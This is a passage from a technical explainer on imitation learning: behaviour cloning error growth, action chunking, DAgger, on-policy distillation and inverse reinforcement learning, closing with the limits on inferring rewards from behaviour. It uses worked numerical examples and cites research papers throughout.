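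The other limit is realisability, the assumption that some candidate policy matches the expert. If none does, some error remains however many records there are, and the older bound, with its fixed $\varepsilon$, becomes relevant again. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and argues for letting the imitator act during training, so that it learns from the states it will reach.

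### Continuous actions

The argument so far relies on the imitator matching the expert's actions exactly for long stretches. That is reasonable for discrete actions such as tokens or joystick buttons, but not for continuous ones such as steering angles. An imitator that predicts 3.02 degrees when the expert chose 3.00 has departed from the expert at the first step.

Small departures would be harmless if they stayed small. Suppose a vehicle halves any sideways deviation at each step on its own, and the expert never has to correct one because the expert is always exactly on the line. Two imitators each make an error of one millimetre per step.

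- The first ignores deviations. Its deviation settles at 2 millimetres.
- The second responds to a deviation by steering further away, by 0.7 times the deviation. Each deviation becomes 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 times as large at the next step, and after fifty steps the vehicle is about 45 metres off the line.

On the expert's records, where the deviation is always zero, both have an error of one millimetre. The data contain nothing that separates them.

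In this example an engineer could make the imitator ignore deviations. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that there are problems where this fix does not work. In these problems the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the dynamics are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Even so, the execution error of every smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's records, so a better loss function would not help.

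The theorem does not cover imitators that are non-smooth, use more than the current state, or act randomly in a way that depends strongly on the state. It also does not cover cases where the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough to show how the expert responds to deviations. Pomerleau created such a spread artificially by shifting images, three decades before the theorem.

Cao and Xie show how randomness in the imitator's policy can help. They require the imitator's action probabilities to change only gradually with the state, so that it would usually take exactly the same action in two nearby states. A deterministic steering function fails this condition because moving a centimetre changes the angle slightly, and even slightly different angles count as different actions. Adding bell-shaped noise to the steering can satisfy it. An imitator that meets the condition mostly acts as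 if it were still on the path when it is slightly off it. If the dynamics are also stable, regret is at most proportional to $H$ times the imitator's total error on the expert's states, with no exponential growth.

### Turning actions into tokens

Rounding continuous actions, known as quantisation, also makes exact agreement possible. It replaces each action with one of a finite number of representative actions, as Waymo's driving model does when it chooses a displacement from a vocabulary. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and is divided into 256 equal bins, rounding to the centre of a bin changes each recorded action by at most about 0.004.

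The imitator now has an additional source of error. Even a perfect copy of the rounded actions differs slightly from the expert at every step. For stable dynamics, policies that change gradually with the state, and an expert who is still stochastic after rounding, Cao and Xie bound the regret, up to constants, by

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average distance between an expert's action and its rounded version. More records shrink the first term but not the second. Cao and Xie also prove that some loss proportional to $H\varepsilon_q$ is unavoidable, so finer bins are the only cure for part of the error.

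How the rounding works matters as much as how fine it is. Equal bins keep similar actions together, but a learned quantiser minimises the average error on the expert's data and may assign two almost identical actions to representatives that are far apart. Cao and Xie construct a case in which such a quantiser has a tiny average error on the expert's data, yet the policy loses a fixed amount of reward at every step when it runs. A slight deviation changes the token to one that stands for a very different action, and the vehicle ends up in a situation the quantiser was not trained to represent well. This is a worst case, but they also point out that one recent robot system, which converted the movement into frequencies and then used bins, outperformed learned alternatives.

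They also propose a remedy that doesn't require a gradual policy. The imitator learns both a policy and a model of the dynamics, simulates a trajectory in that model from the real starting state, and then executes the planned actions without observing the real states that follow. The policy receives only simulated states, which resemble the expert's, and the $H^2$ in the second term falls to $H$. However, the method requires learning an accurate model, and the imitator can't respond to unexpected events during execution. Cao and Xie suggest using the method over short stretches, which is similar to something robot builders already do.

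### Predicting several actions at once

In action chunking, the imitator predicts the next $k$ actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. Nearly every large robot-learning project now does this. It seems odd that acting on old information helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanations.

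One popular explanation is that chunks reproduce the smooth, connected movements of human demonstrators. Another is that chunks of ten actions reduce a task of 100 decisions to ten, leaving fewer opportunities for error. Lazzati and colleagues built a delayed policy to separate these two effects from the effect of acting on old information. It chooses a new action at every step, so it makes as many decisions as ordinary cloning and has no connected chunks, but it bases each action on an observation from several steps earlier.

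The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated robot tasks. Libero-90 is a suite of 90 household tasks, Libero-10 has ten tasks, and the other two are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

| | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
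| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, the delayed policy improved about as much as chunking did, or more, so improvement there doesn't require connected movements or fewer decisions.

Older observations help an imitator partly because of how people move. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators reached the handle and paused for several steps before pulling. An imitator given only the current image cannot determine how long it has been waiting. It learns to wait with some probability at each step, so the length of the pause becomes random instead of regular. A policy given an older image, in which the arm is still approaching, can predict when the pull begins. Across Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current one did.

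That can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks with the most such behaviour were not the ones where chunking helped most. The rest of the benefit on Libero seems to come from slower accumulation of errors. An imitator drifts gradually, so an observation from ten steps ago shows a state closer to the expert's than the present one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in a worst-case model with smooth, deterministic dynamics, the regret of an ordinary cloned policy can grow like $2^H\varepsilon$. With chunks or delays of length $k$, it grows at most like $(k+1)^{H/k}\varepsilon$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, whether the policy uses chunks or delays. Neither number is a forecast for a real robot.

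On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like that of an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. A chunking model learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on, while a policy with a fixed delay learns only one of these relationships. When they drew the delay at random at each step, the policy performed almost as well as chunking on all the simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 attempts per task for each method, the random delay matched or exceeded chunking, while the fixed delay generally fell short. Combining several separately trained models helped further. On a difficult two-armed task, success rose from 12.6% with ordinary chunks to 41.5%.

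These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies could no longer replace chunks, although chunks of five actions restored much of the performance. People probably revise their movements only a few times a second, so at high recording speeds several actions come from a single decision.

### Asking the expert again

Delays and chunks slow the drift away from the expert's states. If the expert is still available, the imitator can instead learn what to do after it has drifted. Ross and colleagues proposed the standard algorithm for this, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation").

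1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may take control some of the time while the program collects states, which keeps a poor early policy from collecting many states that a better one would never reach. In the experiments, however, the best results often came from the simplest version, in which the imitator always has control after the first round and the expert only labels the states.

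The guarantee depends on the recoverability parameter $u$, which is the most reward that a single mistake can lose, in any state the imitator reaches, if the expert then takes over. A driver who takes over a van half a metre off-centre can return it to the middle within seconds, so $u$ is small. If the mistake is dropping a glass, even an expert can't undo it, and $u$ may be as large as all the remaining reward.

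To derive the bound, compare two runs. In one, the imitator acts for $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. In the other, the expert takes over one step sooner. The runs differ in a single action, which costs at most $u$ and only when the imitator disagrees with the expert. Adding up these differences over all $H$ steps turns a run by the expert alone into a run by the imitator alone, so

$$\text{regret} \le u\,H\varepsilon',$$

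where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate on the imitator's own states. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 3 when $u = 3$. When $u = 100$, it is 100 again, as it was for cloning.

DAgger is a way of making $\varepsilon'$ small. Each new policy is the one that would have done best on all the states collected so far, and a result from online learning theory limits how much worse such a sequence can do than the best single policy in hindsight. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$, at least one policy in the sequence has an error on its own states that exceeds that best policy's average error by at most about $1/H$. Multiplying this excess by $uH$ gives an amount that doesn't grow with the horizon. The best policy's error remains, so DAgger can't compensate for a model that is too simple to act well in both the expert's states and its own.

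DAgger is most useful when the model can't represent the expert perfectly and mistakes are easy to correct, as in much of driving. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that questioning the expert doesn't improve the worst case. Their result assumes that the model can represent the expert, and the worst case includes tasks where mistakes are hard to undo.

Labelling is the practical obstacle, because a person must watch a recording of a car they aren't steering and say how they would have steered, without feeling the car respond. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a kart-racing game, but for Super Mario Bros. they used a planning program, which could easily label thousands of states. Robot projects often let a person take over during a run instead, a practice that belongs with filtering records by success.

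### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a small language model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), an expert that is even easier to query. In the simple version, the teacher writes responses and the student learns them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning. The student therefore trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

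On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea. The student generates a response, and the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions. The teacher can process a finished response in one pass, which is much faster than generating one, and nobody has to build an environment. Unlike DAgger, the usual version discards each batch of responses after using it, because the student has changed by then.

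The loss is usually the average, over tokens the student wrote, of

$$\ln\frac{\text{student's probability}}{\text{teacher's probability}}.$$

If the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave 0.01, that token contributes ln(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. A token to which both gave the same probability contributes nothing. The average contribution over the tokens the student writes is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalises the student for writing things that the teacher wouldn't. Log loss on the teacher's text mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to things that the teacher might write. When the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, log loss tends to spread the student's probability thinly over everything the teacher does, while the reverse divergence lets it specialise in a part that it can do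 well.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same student with eight billion parameters, which had already learned from responses written by larger models and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

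*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compares the method with further cloning. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought a model of the same size to 60% on that test, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. This extrapolated figure is the weakest part of the comparison, but the advantage over further cloning fits the theory that a student that can't fully represent its teacher gains from practising on its own text.

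The teacher's predictions are useful only to the extent that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. If the student has made an algebra mistake in line three, the teacher predicts what would plausibly follow a text containing that mistake, which may be a confident line four that carries it forward. In DAgger's terms, the labels then come from an expert who doesn't notice the mistake. Some newer methods give the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer, but this raises difficulties because the student can't see that information.

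### How failure shows

Failed cloning typically shows up as a low loss on held-out records but poor performance when the policy acts, as with the driving models in CARLA. Lazzati and colleagues saw this on several tasks in the Libero benchmark, where the policy that used the current observation predicted held-out actions about as well as any delayed policy but succeeded much less often than chunking did.

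The machinery that carries out the actions can produce the same pattern. Many robot policies output a target position, and a controller pulls the arm towards it like a spring with a damper. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that the bound on the chance of failure depends on the prediction loss multiplied by how strongly the controller turns prediction errors into movement. In the simplest case, a single joint whose prediction errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the position error is proportional to

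$$\frac{\sigma^2 \times \text{stiffness}}{2 \times \text{damping}}.$$

Suppose one policy has a loss of 1, a stiffness of 4 and a damping of 1, and another has a loss of 2, a stiffness of 1 and a damping of 2. The formula gives 2 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, so the arm strays much less under the second, even though its loss is twice as high. Someone choosing by held-out loss alone would pick the wrong policy. Seo's analysis assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero, so it underestimates how far the arm strays under a policy that always errs in the same direction.

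An imitator can perform poorly for several reasons, and a few simple tests help to tell them apart. The first is to compare its return with the expert's. If the imitator does as well as the expert but the return is still too low, cloning has worked and the problem is the recorded behaviour.

If the expert does much better than the imitator, short runs of the imitator from states partway through recorded trajectories can help identify why. If it succeeds over ten steps from almost anywhere on the expert's path but fails over 200, it is accumulating errors. If it fails within ten steps at the same point every time, the problem is local, such as a pause, a fork or information that the expert had but the imitator's input lacks.

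Starting the imitator slightly off the expert's path tests how it responds to deviations, which held-out records rarely cover. This test would easily distinguish the two imitators with the one-millimetre error, because after a ten-centimetre push one returns to the line and the other steers away from it. If the deviation grows, the records need more variety around the expert's path. This can come from shifted images, deliberately disturbed demonstrations or further questions to the expert.

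If the expert can still label new states, the most informative measure is the imitator's error rate on states from its own runs, compared with its error rate on held-out expert records. If it is 1% on the expert's states and 15% on the imitator's, DAgger or on-policy distillation is likely to help. If both are 1% and the runs still fail, a few of the errors must be very serious, and more labels of the same kind will probably change little. If both are high, the model is too simple, has too little data or lacks information that the expert used. In the last case, training on states from its own runs will not supply the missing information.

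## Inferring a reward from behaviour

A driving policy trained by behaviour cloning has no example to copy when it drifts to the edge of the road, because the expert never drove there. With a reward that describes the expert's goal, a learner could work out how to get back. Apprenticeship learning infers a reward by inverse reinforcement learning and uses it to find a policy that performs as well as the expert.

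### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easiest case. We know the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy, and the policy is optimal. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert's policy from then on. A reward explains the expert if, in every state,

$$Q(s,\text{expert's action}) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

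A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Under that reward every policy is optimal, not just the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This is a sensible convention, but the records don't show that the alternatives were much worse.

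The zero reward is less of a problem if the expert makes mistakes. With a zero reward, a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose all actions equally often, so a 60/40 split is evidence against that reward. The same split gives the gap of 0.405 found earlier.

### Matching the expert's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an imitator can do as well as the expert without finding the true reward. The paper assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. For a driver, the features might be kilometres on a motorway or the number of stop signs. The weight vector $w$ is unknown, but its length is at most 1.

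The feature expectations of a policy are its average totals of each feature over a trajectory:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

(Abbeel and Ng discount later steps, which doesn't affect the argument.) The average return of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the imitator's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

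$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) - w\cdot\mu(\pi)| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

This holds for any permitted weights, so we don't need to know the expert's weights. The algorithm finds a policy with matching totals as follows.

1. Average the feature totals over the expert's trajectories. Start a list of policies with any policy at all.
2. Find the mixture of listed policies whose totals come closest to the expert's. (To follow a mixture, draw one policy at random before each trajectory and keep to it.)
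3. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, stop and use that mixture.
4. Otherwise, set $w$ to the direction that leads from the mixture's totals to the expert's. This is the reward under which the expert most outperforms everything on the list.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that reward, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Each round makes progress because the expert's policy outperforms the mixture under the new reward by exactly the remaining distance. The best policy for that reward does at least as well as the expert, so adding it to the list lets the mixture move closer. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds depends on the number of features and the tolerance, not on the number of states.

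Suppose a driver has four routes to work and we have records of 100 trips.

| Route | Motorway (km) | Riverside (km) | Expert's trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Motorway | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| River road | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined | 2 | 1.5 | 80 |

The expert's average totals are 1.6 km of motorway and 1.2 km of riverside. We start with a policy that always takes the back streets, so its totals are zero. The direction from these totals to the expert's is (0.8, 0.6). Using this direction as the reward weights, the motorway route has the highest score, 3.2. The closest mixture of back streets and motorway has totals of (1.6, 0), so the next weights are (0, 1), and the river road has the highest score, 3. A mixture of 20% back streets, 40% motorway and 40% river road matches the expert's totals exactly.

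The algorithm used two different rewards along the way, and neither needs to be the expert's. The mixture also never takes the combined route, which the expert chose on 80 trips. This difference in routes doesn't change the average return for any driver who values each kilometre of motorway and riverside at some fixed rate. But a driver who wants some of each on every trip would be disappointed most days, and the guarantee doesn't cover that preference because it isn't a weighted sum of the two totals.

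The expert's totals are also only estimates. With 100 trips like these, their sampling error is about 0.1, which adds to the tolerance.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one that spreads its probability most evenly over trajectories, as measured by entropy, because any other choice would build in a preference that the totals don't support. If the world is deterministic, the solution has the form

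$$p_w(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot f(\tau')},$$

where $f(\tau)$ contains the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$. This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to whole trajectories. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as likely.

To fit the weights, we minimise the log loss on the expert's trajectories, or equivalently maximise the average log probability, $w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) - \ln Z(w)$. The derivative of $\ln Z(w)$ is the model's own average of the feature totals, so the gradient is

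$$\mu(\pi_E) - \mathbb{E}_{p_w}[f(\tau)].$$

If the expert's trips include more motorway than the model's, the weight on motorway goes up. The function being maximised has no false peaks, so small steps of this kind lead to the best fit. Fitting stops when the model's totals match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to this method.

With both weights at zero, the model takes each of the four routes equally often and averages 1.5 km of motorway and 1.125 km of riverside per trip. The expert averages more of both, so both weights rise until they settle at 0.072 per kilometre of motorway and 0.096 per kilometre of riverside. The model then takes the back streets on 20% of trips and each of the other three routes on 26.7%. Unlike the previous method, this one gives a single reward and a single policy.

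The expert took the combined route on 80% of trips, three times as often as the fitted model predicts. A clone that only records the route frequencies has an average log loss of 0.50 per trip, against 1.38 for the fitted reward. A gap this large probably means that the features leave out something the expert cares about.

The same idea applies without hand-picked features if a neural network computes the reward. In the usual loop, as Wu and Choudhury (2024) describe it in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, the program runs the current policy, changes the network so that the reward rises on the expert's steps and falls on the learner's, improves the policy by reinforcement learning, and repeats. They point out that this puts a hard problem (reinforcement learning) inside a presumably easier one (imitation). To help the inner learner, they train it on the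 expert's steps as well and use the expert's next action when estimating how good a state is. On four simulated robots, this reached 70% of the expert's performance between 2.1 and 18 times as fast.

### When the world is random

For outcomes that depend partly on chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential in the trajectory formula by the transition probabilities. This is an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on what people do. Where chance matters, the result is too optimistic.

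Take the earlier choice between a safe 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3. With a reward equal to the payoff, the formula gives

- safe: $e^1 \approx 2.72$
- risky: $0.25\,e^3 + 0.75\,e^0 \approx 5.77$

so it predicts that the expert will gamble 68% of the time, although the gamble is worth less on average. The exponential makes the lucky trajectory so attractive that the model acts as though the expert could choose to be lucky. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't help much. At any scale, the formula puts the safe choice at no more than about 50.4%, so it can't account for an expert who wants the payoff and plays safe 60% of the time.

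Ziebart's later work on maximum causal entropy corrects this by treating the actor's choices and the world's responses differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as a softened value,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha\ln\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big],$$

with each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ controls how random the expert is. The average over next states is now outside the exponential, so luck enters at its true odds. In the example, the comparison is between $e^1$ and $e^{0.75}$, which gives 56% safe, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives 60%.

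### Matching states and actions

How well feature matching works depends on the list of features. The most detailed list has one feature for every combination of state and action. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each combination. For any reward that depends only on the state and action, the policy's average return is a weighted sum of these visit counts, so an imitator with the expert's occupancy measure also has the expert's average return. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes most imitation algorithms, including cloning, as ways to approximate this match.

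Nobody can list every camera image, so Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a classifier to do the comparison.

1. Run the imitator and collect the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the expert.
3. Use reinforcement learning to improve the imitator, with a reward such as $-\ln(1-D)$, which is high where the classifier mistakes the imitator for the expert.
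4. Repeat until the classifier can do no better than guess.

If a combination makes up a share $d_E$ of the expert's visits and a share $d$ of the imitator's, the best possible classifier outputs $D = d_E/(d_E+d)$. Suppose the expert spends 3% of the time braking at a certain junction and the imitator only 1%. Then $D$ is 0.75 and the reward for braking there is 1.39. As the imitator brakes there more often, $D$ falls towards 0.5 and the reward towards 0.69. Once the two match everywhere, the reward is 0.69 everywhere, and a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. This method therefore gives us a policy, but usually not a reward we can use in another task.

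Matching how often the expert visits each state and action also doesn't capture the expert's attitude to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives a player 1 point or none, and the player may then take another point or leave it. An expert who takes it only after losing the toss always finishes with 1 point. An imitator that doesn't remember the toss and takes the point half the time matches these frequencies and also averages 1 point. But it finishes with 0 or 2 points in half of all games. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a gap this large can arise in as few as three steps for every policy that ignores the past. They propose letting the imitator's choices depend on the reward it has collected so far.

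### What a reward adds to cloning

How often a policy takes an action in a state equals how often it visits the state multiplied by the probability that it chooses the action there. An imitator that matches the expert's frequencies for every state and action must therefore also match the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits, as a perfect clone does. If the records are unlimited, the model can represent the expert, and conditions don't change, inverse reinforcement learning has no advantage over cloning and takes more computation.

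Behaviour cloning and matching the expert's state visits differ when the imitation is imperfect. A clone learns only from states the expert visited, whereas an imitator that matches visits is also penalised for visiting states the expert would not, which trains it to return. To learn how to return, it needs the environment's dynamics, either from a simulator or from practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, for lookup-table policies and deterministic experts, knowing the transition probabilities reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the episode length.

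Wu and Choudhury used a small artificial task to test whether a learner can recover after leaving the expert's path. The learner descends a tree with seven levels, and only the leftmost path has a reward. The expert's recorded descents all follow that path perfectly. At every step, the learner's chosen action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. One action leads back up to the previous branching point, so a learner that has left the path can return to it, but the expert never needed to do this.

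The clone could not recover from wrong branches because it had no records from them. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the expert's steps added to its practice data, learned to climb back to the expert's path and reached higher returns. Climbing was worthwhile because the inferred reward was high on that path and the method had learned from practice that going up led there.

This fairly shows what cloning can't do with those records, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring a reward, because only the learner that inferred a reward practised with shaky hands. If the expert's hands had also been shaky, or the expert had labelled the clone's own states through DAgger, a clone could have learned to recover too.

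A stronger reason to infer the reward is that it can still apply when conditions change. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that chose its footsteps by optimising a cost inferred from expert demonstrations. New terrain required different footsteps, but the cost of a bad foothold was much the same, so the robot could plan again. A cloned policy would have worked only if the old pattern of steps suited the new terrain.

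In the third case, the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it produces. In a city with 1,000 junctions and 1,000 destinations, a table listing which way to turn at each junction for each destination has a million entries. If the driver only cares about time and tolls, the reward has two weights, and a few dozen trips may be enough to estimate them. A planner with an accurate map can then use those weights to compute the turns.

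### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

All of this requires an inferred reward that is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate found that several kinds of ambiguity about the reward remain however many records there are, even when the observer knows the expert's exact policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the rule by which the expert turns rewards into choices.

One is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

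$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, this could mean a bonus of 5 for entering a car park and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The bonuses and penalties cancel along a trajectory, apart from a term for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and the expert behaves exactly as before.

Another ambiguity arises because the expert's choices depend only on an action's reward averaged over its possible outcomes. An action that gives a reward of 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise looks the same as one that always gives 0.75. Skalse and Abate proved that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts, these two ambiguities are the only ones. In the original environment, it doesn't matter which of the rewards that fit the policy the algorithm finds, because they all rank policies in the same order as the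 true reward.

An optimal expert's behaviour shows only which actions are best, not whether the others are slightly worse or disastrous. We can still use the inferred reward to identify an optimal policy if the expert takes every action that ties for best. But we generally can't use it to rank the remaining policies, which matters if the imitator can't carry out the best one.

Trouble starts when somebody uses the reward under different conditions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and likewise in the other directions. Consider two rewards of this kind:

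- The first gives 1 for any move that ends further right, and −1 for any move that ends further left.
- The second gives −1 for moving straight right but 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left.

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" is worth 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing "left" is worth −1, and "up" and "down" are worth 0. No amount of behaviour on this grid can therefore distinguish the two rewards. If the grid were not slippery and moves always went where the agent intended, going right would be better under the first reward and going left would be better under the second.

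A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem for potential shaping. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and a detour passes through some state. A bonus of 90 for entering the state and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. If we then plan with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts as 95, so the shaping alone lowers the detour's value by 5 points. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, the reduction is 500 points.

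Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. After any change in the dynamics, however small, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour are at a distance of 1 in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, if actions affect what happens next.

| What the records leave open | In the original task | When conditions change |
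|---|---|---|
| The overall scale of the reward | Harmless | Matters if somebody adds a new cost or benefit, such as a fee |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can reverse choices if the discount factor changes, but not if only the dynamics do |
| How an action's reward is divided among its outcomes | Harmless | Can reverse choices if the odds of the outcomes change |
| How bad the actions are that an optimal expert avoids | Harmless if the imitator can act optimally | Matters as soon as the best action is unavailable |

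These results describe the worst case. Few people want to move diagonally but not straight, and an algorithm that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to infer that they do. Skalse and Abate discuss how to build such preferences into the analysis, and find that most of their results still hold. In practice, limiting the reward to a short list of features is often more effective. If a driver's reward consists of two weights per kilometre, it cannot include a bonus at one car park and a charge at its exit. But this replaces the ambiguity with an assumption that nothing else matters to the driver, which can be wrong, as it was for the commuter who liked combined routes.

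Observing the same expert in several environments also reduces the ambiguity, as earlier work cited by Skalse and Abate shows. In the example, a few moves on a dry grid would have resolved it.

### When the expert does not fit the model

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. Real people don't follow any of the standard rules exactly, so we also need to know how wrong the assumed rule can be. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for this, again for an observer with unlimited records.

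| Assumed expert | The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the real expert ... | It ranks all policies correctly if the real expert ... |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | is optimal, and takes every action that ties for best | (almost never) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | maximises causal entropy, with any $\alpha$ |

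The middle entry for the Boltzmann-rational model is encouraging, since it allows many kinds of mistake, but the inferred reward can still misjudge the actions below the best one. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the expert chooses the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational expert would choose the second action far more often than the third, so an observer who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the second and third are equally bad, each 2.89 below the best. The inferred reward still ranks the best action first, but if that action becomes unavailable, it gives no reason to prefer the action worth 9 to the one worth 0.

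Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard models, even the slightest error about the dynamics or the discount factor can lead to a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person takes 10 now over 12 in five days because they discount by 10% a day, so the later payment is worth about 7.1 to them now. An observer who assumes a discount of 1% a day concludes that the later payment is worth no more than 10.5 on arrival, when it is really worth 12. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will seem to dislike bridges. The paper adds that people seem to discount hyperbolically, with a rate that changes with the delay, so any fixed discount factor is wrong to some extent.

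A small error in the observed policy can also have a large effect. If an expert plays safe 49% of the time and the records show 51%, the inferred preference changes from slightly against the safe action to slightly in favour. Skalse and Abate's proof concerns cases like this, where the reward is close to zero and the expert is nearly indifferent. Mistakes usually do little harm when the stakes are low, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The error becomes a problem if somebody scales up the inferred reward and optimises it as though the preference were strong.

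### Separating values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn an expert's biases along with the reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, with all its competence and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

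The 100 choices between safe and risky show how this works. At least three explanations give 60% safe:

- The person wants the payoff and usually picks the better action ($\beta = 1.62$).
- The person wants to avoid the payoff and usually picks the worse action for that aim ($\beta = -1.62$).
- The person wants nothing and has a habit.

Raising the safe payoff to 2 would again separate a fixed habit from a pursuit of the payoff, but a person with both signs reversed would respond exactly as the pursuer does. The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so no experiment on behaviour can distinguish these explanations. (The habit can survive too, if we allow it to be a list of what the person does at each payoff.)

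The choice of explanation is crucial for helping the person but irrelevant for predicting or copying them. An assistant that accepts the first explanation will choose the safe action on the person's behalf, while one that accepts the second will choose the gamble, treating the person's behaviour as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward compatible with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

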